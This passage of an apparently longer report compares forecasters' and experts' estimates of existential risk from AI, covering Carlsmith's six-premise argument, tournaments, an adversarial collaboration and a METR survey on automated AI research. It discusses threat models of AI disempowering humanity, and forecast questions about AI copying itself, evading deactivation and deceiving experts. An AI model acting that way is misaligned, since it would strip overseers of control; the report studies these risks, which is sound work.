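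| 4. High-impact failures | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters thought APS systems were more likely to become feasible than Carlsmith did, saw stronger incentives to build them, and expected more difficulty in making them safe. Their probability that all three of these premises hold is twice his. But if those three hold, the superforecasters' figures imply only a 0.5% chance that the other three do too, compared with about 25% on Carlsmith's. The largest single difference is on disempowerment, where his probability is eight times theirs.

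The superforecasters also estimated the overall probability directly. Their median answer was 1%, about five times the product of their medians for the six premises. One reason is that the product of medians can differ from the median of people's individual products. Suppose three people answer two questions, giving 2% and 50%, 50% and 2%, and 2% and 2%. Multiplying each person's answers gives 1%, 1% and 0.04%, so the median product is 1%. But the median answer to each question is 2%, and the product of those medians is only 0.04%. In the first round the difference went the other way, with a product of medians of 0.9% and a median overall answer of 0.3%.

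Some forecasters also gave an overall probability far higher than the product of their answers on the six premises. In the first round, one forecaster's six answers multiply to about 0.007%, but their overall answer was 5%. Another's multiply to 0.4%, but their overall answer was 15%. These forecasters may have distrusted the multiplication or misread a conditional question as an unconditional one.

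Dividing the overall figures by the probability of premise 1 gives something close to the risk at a stated capability level, P(catastrophe | c). This is about 8% for Carlsmith and, using the direct answer, a little over 1% for the superforecasters. Both figures cover only the years to 2070, so if APS systems became feasible in 2065, only five years of risk would count. In a supplementary question, the superforecasters assumed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist by 2070 and gave a median estimate of 6% for the chance that loss of control of it would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. The later date may explain as much of the difference between 1% and 6% as the change from APS systems to AGI does.

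### How definitions affected the answers

The superforecasters gave APS systems an 80% chance of being feasible by 2070, but AGI only a 40% chance of existing by then. People usually take "AGI" to mean a system about as able as humans across most or all intellectual work, whereas an APS system has to excel only at some tasks that bring power. The APS question was also about what would be possible and affordable to build, while the AGI question was about what would exist. The two answers are therefore compatible, though Carlsmith wondered whether the differences in definition justify such a large gap. Someone could report that superforecasters give "dangerous AI" a 40% or an 80% chance by 2070, depending on which of the two levels they considered dangerous.

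One superforecaster, an AI expert, also saw two possible readings of "strategic awareness" and answered every question twice, once for each reading. Carlsmith averaged the two sets of answers in the public spreadsheet because they were distorting the median. That was a reasonable fix for the spreadsheet, but the average doesn't represent the forecaster's view under either reading. Carlsmith says that strategic awareness comes in degrees, and at least two of the earlier reviewers asked him to make the concept clearer. The other 20 superforecasters each gave a single set of answers, but they may not all have had the same reading in mind.

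The superforecasters were most sharply divided on premise 6, that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. In the first round, eight gave it a chance of 20% or less, while ten gave it 78% or more. The median was 20% among those classed as AI experts and 95% among the rest. A forecaster can give a low answer on this premise without doubting AI's abilities. Leopold Aschenbrenner, one of the earlier reviewers, gave 50%, partly because he thought the AI systems' values might be only slightly wrong and might even be better than human ones. An estimate of loss of control itself should leave out premise 6, which raises the superforecasters' product to 0.5%.

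### Why disempowerment might be unlikely

Several of the earlier reviewers also thought disempowerment fairly or very unlikely, and their reasons show how someone can expect serious failures without expecting humanity to lose control. Aschenbrenner put the probability at 20%. He argued that a misaligned APS system would appear in a world that also had many other advanced AI systems, better cybersecurity and controls on computing power. He compared such a system to a hostile great power with 1.4 billion people and the world's second-largest military, which other countries keep in check. He made an exception for cases where AI improves extremely fast or many systems deceive people together over a long period.

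The comparison with a state is only partly convincing. States consist of people, who cannot copy themselves and often disagree with their governments. Carlsmith points out that copies of an AI system might coordinate much better than human groups do. Still, he accepts much of the argument that humans would correct the problem. A trillion dollars of damage is only about six Hurricane Katrinas, and governments might respond to failures on that scale with recalls, new laws or international bans. He gave disempowerment a 40% probability because he thought the situation would look dire by then but not hopeless.

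Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021) that the world is unlikely to get such a warning. He thinks few systems could do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone, so AI could pass through that range of capability very quickly. He also expects people to waste any warning they get, and cites the weak response to pandemic risks after Covid-19. In reply, Carlsmith said he had been considering revising premise 5 to allow for a stronger link between trillion-dollar damage and disempowerment. He disagreed about the response to warnings, and pointed to how strongly countries had reacted to the much smaller disasters at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island.

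Part of this disagreement may come from the wording of premise 4, which counts the damage that all misaligned APS systems cause together. Someone who imagines thousands of systems stealing money over several years will think much more has to happen before disempowerment than someone who imagines one system attacking a country's infrastructure. The survey could not distinguish between these two views.

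### What the earlier reviewers estimated

Twelve of the earlier reviewers allowed Carlsmith to publish their figures. The table gives the figures for six of these reviewers, from the lowest overall estimate to one of the highest.

| Reviewer | APS systems feasible | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | All six premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Thorstad | 75% | 30% | 0.5% | 0.00002% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 65% | 20% | 0.5% |
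| David Wallace | 10% | 95% | 75% | 2% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 10% | 90% | 2% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 80% | 30% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 95% | 65% |

Wallace and the anonymous engineer both put the overall chance of catastrophe at 2%, for almost opposite reasons. Wallace doubted that APS systems would be feasible by 2070 but thought them very dangerous if they were, so his answers imply a 20% chance of catastrophe if the systems are feasible. The engineer was confident that they would be feasible but expected early warnings to prevent large failures, which implies a chance of about 2% under the same condition.

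The reviewers differed from the superforecasters mainly on disempowerment. Among the eleven who estimated it separately, the median was 50%, ten times the superforecasters' final median and somewhat above Carlsmith's own estimate. Their median for all six premises was still just under 3%, because several of them thought an earlier premise unlikely. Their answers show that low overall estimates don't always come from confidence that humans would stay in control, although the twelve reviewers, whom Open Philanthropy approached, are not a representative sample of any profession.

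### Whether six steps make the estimate too low

Soares also objects to the method because people like to appear reasonably uncertain, so they tend to put each step of an argument near 50%. An argument with n steps then comes out at around 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 12.5% for three steps and 1.6% for six. He feared that Carlsmith's 5% was mostly a product of this "multi-stage fallacy". He also thinks people don't take the word "given" seriously enough. If the first few premises have come true, all of the premises may have a shared cause, such as general incompetence, and the later probabilities should then be very high.

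Soares gave the premises in a three-premise version of the argument 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. His quick answers to all six premises multiplied to 69%, and he took the drop as a sign that he had not fully corrected for the bias. Kokotajlo's six answers multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%.

Carlsmith had anticipated the objection, acknowledging that people may fail to update on earlier premises and that adding premises may lower the final probability. He also called his figure a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen even if some premises were false. For instance, someone might build APS systems out of curiosity, even without strong incentives. He thought such cases would add only a percentage point or two. An appendix to his report reduces the argument to three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again give a result of about 5%. He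 considered this a weak test because he was used to thinking in terms of the original six.

His main reply to Soares was that some claims do require many things to happen. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and soon afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, you should multiply the probabilities. A single direct estimate can hide such requirements. In his view, the arrival of advanced AI, the difficulty of alignment and people's failure to cope are separate matters, and a reasonable person can be uncertain about each. Svarc's *Defending Alignment* discusses an argument with only two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that they will destroy humanity if they do. That version is less open to Soares's objection, but its second premise contains nearly everything that Carlsmith and the superforecasters disagreed about.

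Soares suggested that a better check is to list what survival requires as well as what catastrophe requires. In his example, survival requires at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a competent research community. If these conditions have probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the probability of survival is only 22.5%. Carlsmith found this helpful but answered that humanity might not need all three to survive. Lifland similarly complained that the six premises lead people to imagine one group of systems taking over, when safety requires that no developer anywhere release a system that could.

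The superforecasters answered an extra question about whether the six steps had lowered their estimates. Their figures are only a limited test of this, because most of their overall answers in the first round matched the product of their six separate answers. The objection that multiple steps lower estimates does little to explain why they disagreed with Carlsmith, who used the same six steps. Their 5% for disempowerment is also far from the cautious 50% that Soares describes. They gave a low answer there because they thought the event unlikely, and using fewer steps would not have changed that.

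### Why Carlsmith changed his mind only slightly

Carlsmith said that the results had moved him only a little towards the superforecasters. The arguments in their written reviews had not persuaded him, and he was unsure how far to trust their numbers alone, since superforecasters have less of a track record on questions about the distant future. He had also already taken into account that many thoughtful people considered the risk lower than he did. He was especially unwilling to defer on premise 6, which he regarded as largely a question of ethics. Experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament likewise kept disagreeing with superforecasters after exchanging arguments.

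Carlsmith's point about premise 6 is sound, but it explains little of the gap, since the product of his probabilities for the other five premises is still about ten times the superforecasters'. His point about unpersuasive arguments is weaker, as he partly conceded. Two people can accept the same considerations and weigh them differently, and good forecasters' greatest advantage may be in how they weigh them, which is hard to explain in a written review. He also recognised that if higher estimates from the superforecasters would have made him more worried, lower ones should make him at least somewhat less worried.

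## Concerned experts and sceptical forecasters compared

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) tested whether experts and superforecasters would come to agree about threats to humanity if they had months to argue and could win prizes for persuading each other. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a group that studies forecasting methods, ran it from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Some of the experts specialised in AI, and others in nuclear war, climate change or biological threats. Participants made forecasts alone, then revised them in teams. Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 soon enough to award a prize for it, so on long-range questions FRI rewarded people for correctly predicting other participants' answers. This encourages careful thought, but it rewards people for predicting the consensus even if it is wrong.

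The median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance that it would cause extinction. The superforecasters' medians were 2.13% and 0.38%. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Neither group persuaded the other much. The two groups often agreed about AI in the near term, and FRI's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that they were about equally accurate on 38 near-term questions.

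A supplementary survey came closer to asking about a capability threshold. When superforecasters assumed that AGI or similarly transformative AI would exist by 2070, their median estimate of the probability of extinction rose from 0.225% to 1%. That is a third of the AI experts' estimate without that assumption, so different expectations about how capable AI will become can't explain the whole gap between the groups.

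Several participants said there was little real argument. The superforecaster Peter McCluskey wrote that the organisers had spread the discussion over 59 questions, and that he would rather have focused on a few cruxes, such as when unaligned AGI would become dangerous. He also noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise. Another participant said that only about a third of their team joined the discussion, and that one member thought humanity could not die out unless God decided to end the world. Others had a better experience, and one found that the best discussions came late in the tournament.

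The groups differed in more than expertise. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, in which concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The background material for the AI question also listed seven earlier estimates of the risk, four of which were 5%. Some participants may have stayed close to that number, as the experiments on question format would suggest.

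### A second attempt with more time

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a follow-up that FRI designed partly to answer these complaints. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why and what evidence would change their minds. It ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023, with 22 participants.

FRI chose 11 "sceptics" from tournament participants who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% and had explained their reasons well. Nine were superforecasters and two were experts. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject, and FRI expected them to put the risk above 10%. It found them first through recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and then through a wider search.

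The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with a population below one million or a world economy below $1 trillion a year. This definition is narrower than those in the AI Impacts survey and Carlsmith's report, because AI systems could take permanent control of a large and prosperous human population without meeting it. One concerned participant lowered their estimate because they had come to think such a takeover was more likely and extinction or collapse less likely.

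Participants debated on an online forum and had a one-to-one video call with someone from the other side every two weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. Both groups could summarise the other's arguments well by the end, but their estimates had hardly converged:

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
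| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |

Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six gave the public and political response to GPT-4 as their reason, so the debate did not cause all of this small change. Scholars in other fields can be similarly stubborn. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of scholars who had completed adversarial collaborations described a change of belief on either side, 24% described none, and 41% said it was complicated.

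The final medians, 20% and 0.12%, differ by a factor of more than 160, while the experts and superforecasters in the tournament differed by a factor of eight on extinction. FRI picked the 22 participants because they disagreed, so the larger ratio doesn't measure how far apart the two professions are. Choosing participants this way was reasonable for studying the reasons for a disagreement, but people who quote the two medians as the views of experts and superforecasters in general are misreading the study.

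### Capability milestones as cruxes

Participants and staff proposed about 250 possible cruxes. FRI turned the best into questions that would resolve by 2030, and asked how likely each event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if the event happened. Each participant spent about ten minutes on most questions and about an hour on a few. The table gives group medians for five questions about what AI can do. Each median was calculated separately, so the figures in one row may come from different people.

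| Event by 2030 | Chance of event: concerned | Chance of event: sceptics | Catastrophe if it happens / if not: concerned | Catastrophe if it happens / if not: sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade deactivation | 25% | 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Unasked, an AI writes and deploys AI software that is better at writing AI software | 10% | 2% | 30% / 20.7% | 0.21% / 0.1% |
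| The computing power needed for the best performance in a major AI field falls 100-fold in a month | 15% | 2% | 32% / 23.1% | 0.3% / 0.1% |
| A large model shows it can keep deceiving human experts | 15% | 5% | 18% / 21.3% | 0.22% / 0.1% |
| An AI system assembles a detailed model car from written instructions | 20% | 5% | 25% / 20% | 0.2% / 0.12% |

The question that most reduced expected disagreement was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar project would conclude that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation "in the wild". A version of this question was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant. No other question was the best crux for more than seven.

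The median sceptic would become ten times as worried if evaluators found these abilities. Sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments about AI seeking power, and a demonstration would give them the kind of evidence they wanted. One sceptic was still unimpressed, because a model might only just have the abilities, the question did not require it to harm anyone, and the discovery would probably lead people to strengthen safeguards.

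The concerned group already expected such abilities to appear, and its members disagreed about what a positive finding would mean. One added ten percentage points because dangerous AI would arrive sooner. Another would have been slightly less worried, because the finding would show that evaluators were doing their job. A third thought that faster progress and a better policy response might offset each other.

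To see how much the question could narrow the gap, Rosenberg and colleagues took the middle pair of participants, whom they call Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2%, and Yael put it at 22.9%, a difference of 22.7 percentage points. If evaluators found the abilities, Blake would go to 0.22% and Yael to 30.5%, so they would be about 30 points apart. If evaluators found nothing by the end of 2030, Blake would go to 0.196% and Yael to 19.4%, about 19 points apart. Combining the pair's views on how likely the finding was gives a probability of 22%, and the expected gap is then

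0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points

The expected gap is one point smaller than at the start. Rosenberg and colleagues measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale and report a fall of 5.35%, or about 1.2 points. On either measure, resolving the best crux would leave about 95% of the gap. The expected narrowing comes entirely from the case where the dangerous abilities don't appear and Yael becomes less worried. If the abilities did appear, the two would be further apart than before.

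The sceptics' low initial estimates limit how much any crux could have been expected to change them. A consistent forecaster's current estimate must equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely they think each one is. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% can therefore see at most a 10% chance of it ever rising to 1%, because a 10% chance of 1% already contributes 0.1% to that average.

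For each group, the most informative question resolving by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop to 6%, and the median sceptic's would not change. The sceptics would learn most if the median superforecaster's estimate reached 5%. Presumably participants expected people they trusted to change their minds only for good reasons, but questions about other people's opinions are of little use to anyone looking for a capability threshold.

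Some familiar milestones were poor cruxes. Whether AI would write published review articles and bestselling apps by itself made no difference to the median participant on either side. Participants also disagreed about what world economic growth above 15% in some year before 2070 would mean for the risk. Ten would become more worried about catastrophe if it happened, eight less worried, and four neither. Some took such growth as a sign of AI powerful enough to be dangerous, and others as a sign that people had managed to control it.

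This shows why such answers are hard to convert into thresholds. Most participants imagined the whole world in which a capability had appeared, including any policy response, and estimated the risk there. A company deciding where to require safeguards needs something closer to an estimate of how much danger the capability adds when everything else stays the same. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about each event separately. It acknowledges in its summary that the events are presumably related and that it doesn't know how people would react to several of them together. This is a serious gap, because loss of control probably requires a combination of abilities.

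The conditional answers were also unstable. After ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant gave a 37% chance of catastrophe if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. After about an hour on a more detailed version of the question, the median was 17%, lower than the group's estimate if no such events occurred. Concerned participants had also said that particular AI policies would barely affect their estimates, but several later lowered them when policymakers began to pay attention.

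### What changes when the outcome changes

The two groups gave almost the same forecast for "powerful AI", defined as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that it would exist by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. If nearly all the risk comes from worlds with powerful AI, dividing each group's final risk estimate by its forecast gives the risk if powerful AI exists by 2100, which is about 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the concerned.

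The sceptics thought this level of ability was far from enough. They expected slow progress in robotics and a long tail of important tasks that still needed people. They also thought people might decide not to deploy powerful AI widely, giving this a median probability of 20%, compared with 4% in the concerned group. Killing every human, they thought, would be very hard. When FRI asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median answers were 2450 for the sceptics and 2045 for the concerned. Concerned participants often reasoned from the history of other species, many of which died out after humans arrived. They thought humanity's prospects would become poor once AI was much more capable than people.

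The gap shrinks when the question covers less extreme harms or a longer period:

| Outcome | Concerned | Sceptics | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 167 |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% | 32 |
| Any of a wider set of harms by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 4.6 |
| Any of the same harms within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 1.3 |

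The wider set includes extinction, the loss of half the human population, and a fall in average self-reported wellbeing below 4 out of 10. Some of these harms could come from people misusing AI, so the near-agreement in the last row doesn't mean the two groups agree about misalignment. The median probability given for AI intentionally causing extinction by 2100 was 12% among the concerned experts and 0.02% among the sceptics. The sceptics gave the higher figure for a large drop in wellbeing through misuse, 4% against 2%.

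A thousand years is also long enough for AI systems to advance far beyond anything a threshold written today would cover. Still, the table shows that many sceptics expect AI to become dangerous eventually. Several found their own numbers alarming, and one wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying calls for the same policy response as a 25% chance.

### Looking for more informative questions

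FRI also asked experts directly which events would change their minds. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes interviews with 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each person first estimated the chance that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100. They then named events that they thought were at least 10% likely and that would substantially change their estimate. In some cases, they did this assuming that an earlier event had already happened. The result is a tree in which each branch leads to a new estimate. The researchers turned the events into 75 precisely worded questions and put them to eight superforecasters.

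They ranked the questions by "value of information", the amount of uncertainty about extinction that a person expects the answer to remove. Let U be the extinction event and C the event in the question. A standard measure of uncertainty about something with probability p is

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

which is zero when p is 0% or 100% and highest at 50%. The value of information is the uncertainty now minus the average uncertainty after learning the answer:

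VOI = H(P(U)) − [P(C) × H(P(U | C)) + P(not C) × H(P(U | not C))]

In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, Alice puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. Her estimate will rise to 28% if it does and fall to 15.7% if it doesn't. Her uncertainty, measured with base-10 logarithms, is 0.2173 now and will be 0.2128 on average after she learns the answer. The difference is 0.0045, about 2% of what she would gain from learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen, which makes this a good question by the standards of the adversarial collaboration.

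An event that would leave the estimate unchanged has no value. In an example the Forecasting Research Institute published with its data, a forecaster who puts the risk at 3% would still put it at 3% after a cyberattack that killed or injured at least a hundred people. An event that would change the estimate a lot also scores low if it is very unlikely. The measure is therefore better suited to choosing what to monitor than to setting thresholds, because a company may want a plan for a very dangerous capability even if it probably won't appear soon.

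McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their questions with the ten AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two public platforms. Nine of the 13 scored higher for informativeness than all ten. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative (p = 0.025). The best question overall, about AI causing large-scale deaths by 2050 with an ineffectual response, scored 6.34% of the maximum, while a popular question about machines matching human intelligence scored 0.14%. For these superforecasters, evidence that AI had done harm mattered far more than AI reaching a general level of ability. The experts put more weight on advanced capabilities and on whether alignment had succeeded.

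The ninefold figure depends on eight people, all relatively sceptical, who made some of the forecasts very quickly. Platforms don't select questions for what they reveal about extinction, so their most popular ones were easy to beat. A high score also shows only that forecasters say they would change their minds, which they might not actually do.

### Familiarity with safety ideas

Sceptics may give low estimates because they don't know the arguments. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested this by asking 111 AI experts, about two-thirds of them academics, how well they knew several ideas from AI safety and whether they agreed with statements about risk. One idea was instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with different goals to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. About 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the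 name.

People who knew AI safety concepts tended to be more worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight (methods of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the others. People who knew about instrumental convergence were less likely to think catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion.

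Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement. His data fit that explanation, but they fit equally well with concern leading to familiarity, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. About 9% of the sample were safety researchers, who know these terms from their work and were much more worried than the rest. Most of them came from the fellowship programme in which Field carried out the survey. Only about 10% of the people he emailed responded, and people interested in safety may have been more likely to respond.

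Field also had respondents read a randomly assigned passage, either a warning about advanced technology or a news article that didn't mention existential risk. No passage clearly changed opinions, but a few minutes of reading is a weak test. In the adversarial collaboration, a much stronger test, sceptics came to know the arguments well and still barely changed their estimates. Their lack of concern therefore isn't explained by ignorance of the arguments, though that may be the reason for some other researchers.

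### An audience at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) is an extreme example of how much the choice of respondents can matter. It reports a March 2026 survey of the audience at a Harvard talk by Nate Soares about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The survey adapted the general AI Impacts question about extinction or severe disempowerment, to which the median AI researcher had answered 5% in 2023. Before the talk, the median answer among 89 attendees was in the 40–60% range.

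Self-selection probably accounts for much of the difference, since people chose to spend an evening on a book with that title, and only about half of the 180 who came completed both surveys. But the comparison has several other confounds:

- The Harvard question told people to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention", which probably raised their answers.
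- Respondents chose from seven ranges, while the AI researchers typed a number. The middle option was 40–60%, which may have attracted people who were unsure.
- More than two years of rapid AI progress separated the surveys.
- Most attendees were not AI researchers, who may know more about the technical obstacles but may also have career reasons to think their work safe.

The survey can't show how much each of these contributed.

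After about an hour of talk, moderated conversation and audience questions, the median estimate moved to the 60–80% range and the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The study had no comparison group, and some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, who was also an author of the study. Kestin and Soares found the largest increases among people who had known little about the subject. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. Unlike in Field's survey, familiarity with the arguments did not predict how worried people were beforehand, perhaps because nearly everyone who came was already worried.

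## The METR pilot on automated AI research

Automated AI R&D means AI systems doing the research and engineering that produces better AI systems. AI developers watch for it partly because progress could become too fast for anyone to notice and fix problems such as misalignment. According to METR, some economic models predict that it could compress many years of progress at the current rate into months. Others doubt that the speed-up would be so large, and even a large one need not end in disaster. In August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute reported a pilot survey in which forecasters estimated separately whether AI that can do research would make progress much faster, and whether much faster progress would lead to extreme events.

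Eight "experts" and ten superforecasters took part. METR invited the experts because they either had done technical research in AI or had experience forecasting its progress. One had a doctorate in computer science, one had a master's degree in a relevant field, and three others had done research in machine learning. All participants first made unconditional forecasts, then made forecasts that assumed AI had achieved certain results in hypothetical evaluations.

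### Effective compute and the threefold test

METR chose effective compute as the unit for its questions about the speed of progress. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the researcher Ajeya Cotra used this measure in a 2020 report on when AI might match humans. She converted improvements in algorithms into the increase in computing power that would have had the same effect.

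METR's definition compares an earlier, weaker model with a later, stronger one. Imagine that the earlier model's developers had to match the later model using the algorithms of their own time, with about three months to adapt them to a larger scale. The growth in effective compute is the factor by which they would have had to multiply their computing power:

growth in effective compute = growth in computing power × growth in algorithmic efficiency

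If the later model used twice the computing power, and its algorithms needed half as much for the same performance, effective compute grew fourfold.

Participants gave the probability that effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 through 2023. METR calls this a threefold acceleration, because progress that used to take a year would take four months.

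Suppose, for illustration, that computing power and algorithmic efficiency both doubled every year from 2018 to 2024. Effective compute then grew fourfold a year, or 4⁶ = 4,096-fold over the six years. To grow that much in two years, it would have to grow 64-fold a year, since 64² is also 4,096. Twelvefold growth, three times the old factor, would fall far short. If computing power still only doubled each year, algorithmic efficiency would have to grow 32-fold a year, which is five doublings instead of one. Algorithmic progress would therefore have to become five times as fast for overall progress to become three times as fast.

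Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, takes this kind of calculation a step further. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so extra labour alone has diminishing effects. In a simple model where labour and computing power for experiments matter equally,

speed of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

and making algorithmic progress five times as fast with the same computing power takes 25 times the labour. The requirement grows over time because researchers find the easier ideas first. The growth rates in the example are invented and the model is crude, but together they show why a company could have AI as good as its own researchers and still not triple its pace. It might be unable to run enough copies, or might lack the computing power for their experiments.

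The definition's weak point is what it means for two very different models to have "the same performance". Earlier work often measured how well models predict text, but that misses gains from post-training, the later stage of training that produces reasoning models, for example. METR instead told participants to imagine a panel of experts judging the models' relative economic value, so each forecaster had to guess the imagined panel's verdict. Even after considerable work on the wording, METR saw signs in the written reasons that some participants had understood the concepts differently.

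### From research ability to faster progress

The median probabilities of a threefold acceleration were as follows.

| Assumption | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI does better than human researchers at open-ended, month-long research projects | 20.5% | 18% |
| AI scores above human level on day-long research tasks | Little change | Little change |
| A panel of experts agrees that AI can replace human researchers | Above 50% | Divided, with some much more sceptical |

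Both groups thought a large acceleration in physical computing power was unlikely and that post-training was the part of the process most likely to speed up.

The day-long tasks came from RE-Bench, a benchmark that compares AI agents with human experts on machine learning research problems. *RE-Bench* (Wijk, 2025) reported that the best agents did better than people when both had two hours for each problem. People scored slightly higher when both had eight hours, and twice as high when both had 32. The pilot asked participants to assume that AI had reached a score of 1.4, which one participant described as roughly the average of the best human scores. Many participants already expected this by 2027, so the assumption gave them little new information. In their written reasons, some also questioned what the benchmark measures. One wrote that developers would end up training to a small, fixed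 set of tasks, perhaps unintentionally. Another thought that novelty and open-ended planning matter most for speeding up research, and that RE-Bench captures neither well.

The month-long projects had more effect. Assuming AI succeeds at them cut the gap between the medians from 12 percentage points to 2.5, and METR concludes that observing whether AI can compete with people on such projects would resolve most of the disagreement about acceleration. This conclusion needs qualifying because nearly all the movement came from the superforecasters. An expert who gives acceleration a 20% chance overall, and 20.5% if AI succeeds at the projects, either considers success very weak evidence of acceleration or already expected AI to succeed. To be consistent, that expert should give acceleration a 19.5% chance if AI fails, assuming they thought success had a 50% chance, or 10.5% if they thought success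 had a 95% chance.

A failure could therefore leave the groups further apart. If AI fails at the projects, the expert who gives success a 50% chance goes to 19.5%. A superforecaster who gives it a 25% chance, and whose other answers match the medians, goes to about 4.7%, almost 15 points lower. In the adversarial collaboration, by contrast, a demonstration of dangerous abilities would have widened the gap. The pilot's two groups started much closer together, so the superforecasters' change of mind brought them almost level with the experts.

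The deadline may also have kept the answers low. METR asked participants to suppose that AI matched top human researchers on various tasks by 2027, and the two years of rapid progress had to end before 2029. Someone who expects automation to triple the pace of progress only after companies have reorganised and built more data centres should still give a low probability. The figure of about 20% is best read as the chance of an almost immediate effect.

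The experts reacted most strongly to the panel's verdict that AI can replace human researchers. That condition is much harder to meet than success at month-long projects, since a researcher's job also includes choosing the projects. But it is awkward as a capability threshold because a panel has to agree on what replacing a researcher means, and it may agree only after companies have started replacing researchers, whereas a company can rerun a test as its models improve. People who distrust AI experts will also learn less from the panel's verdict than from a test result.

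### From faster progress to extreme events

Participants also forecast four extreme events, which METR chose as broad signs of very rapid growth or instability. The events included world energy consumption doubling or halving within a year and disasters on the scale of Covid-19. For every event, the experts' median forecast was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%.

Both groups became considerably more worried when they assumed a threefold or even a tenfold acceleration, but this did not close the gap between them. Their estimates rose by similar factors, so the superforecasters' estimates hardly changed in absolute terms. A probability of 18% can increase at most 5.6-fold before it reaches 100%, and 0.5% multiplied by the same factor is still below 3%.

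The groups could therefore agree about which capability matters and still set different thresholds, like respondents A and B in the earlier invented example. Suppose that acceleration doubles the risk of some extreme event, from 18% to 36% for an expert and from 0.5% to 1% for a superforecaster. Both could tell a regulator that acceleration is the development to watch. But if the regulator tolerates a 5% risk, the expert would consider the risk too high even without acceleration, while the superforecaster would consider it acceptable even with acceleration.

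The written reasons point to two sources of disagreement. Experts generally took a threefold acceleration to imply AGI, and expected AGI to massively change energy consumption. Superforecasters were split on whether the acceleration implied AGI. They also doubted that AGI would cause such a change or a Covid-level disaster, because they expected technical and physical obstacles and human intervention.

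The two groups seem to disagree mainly about what AGI could do to the world, as in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. If they had differed only over whether acceleration implies AGI, a tenfold acceleration should have brought them together, since it presumably suggests AGI more strongly, but the gap remained. Someone could consistently expect AI systems to become brilliant researchers and still doubt that world energy use could double in twelve months, because it depends on power stations, mines and factories that take years to build.

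The experts' figures also suggest that many of them did not think a threefold acceleration was necessary for extreme events. Their median for acceleration before 2029 was 20%, barely higher than their lowest median for any of the events. Either they thought these events would almost always follow acceleration, or they thought the events could happen without it or after a later one. If many of them held the second view, a policy that required safeguards only after a threefold acceleration would miss much of the risk they had in mind.

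### How much weight the pilot can bear

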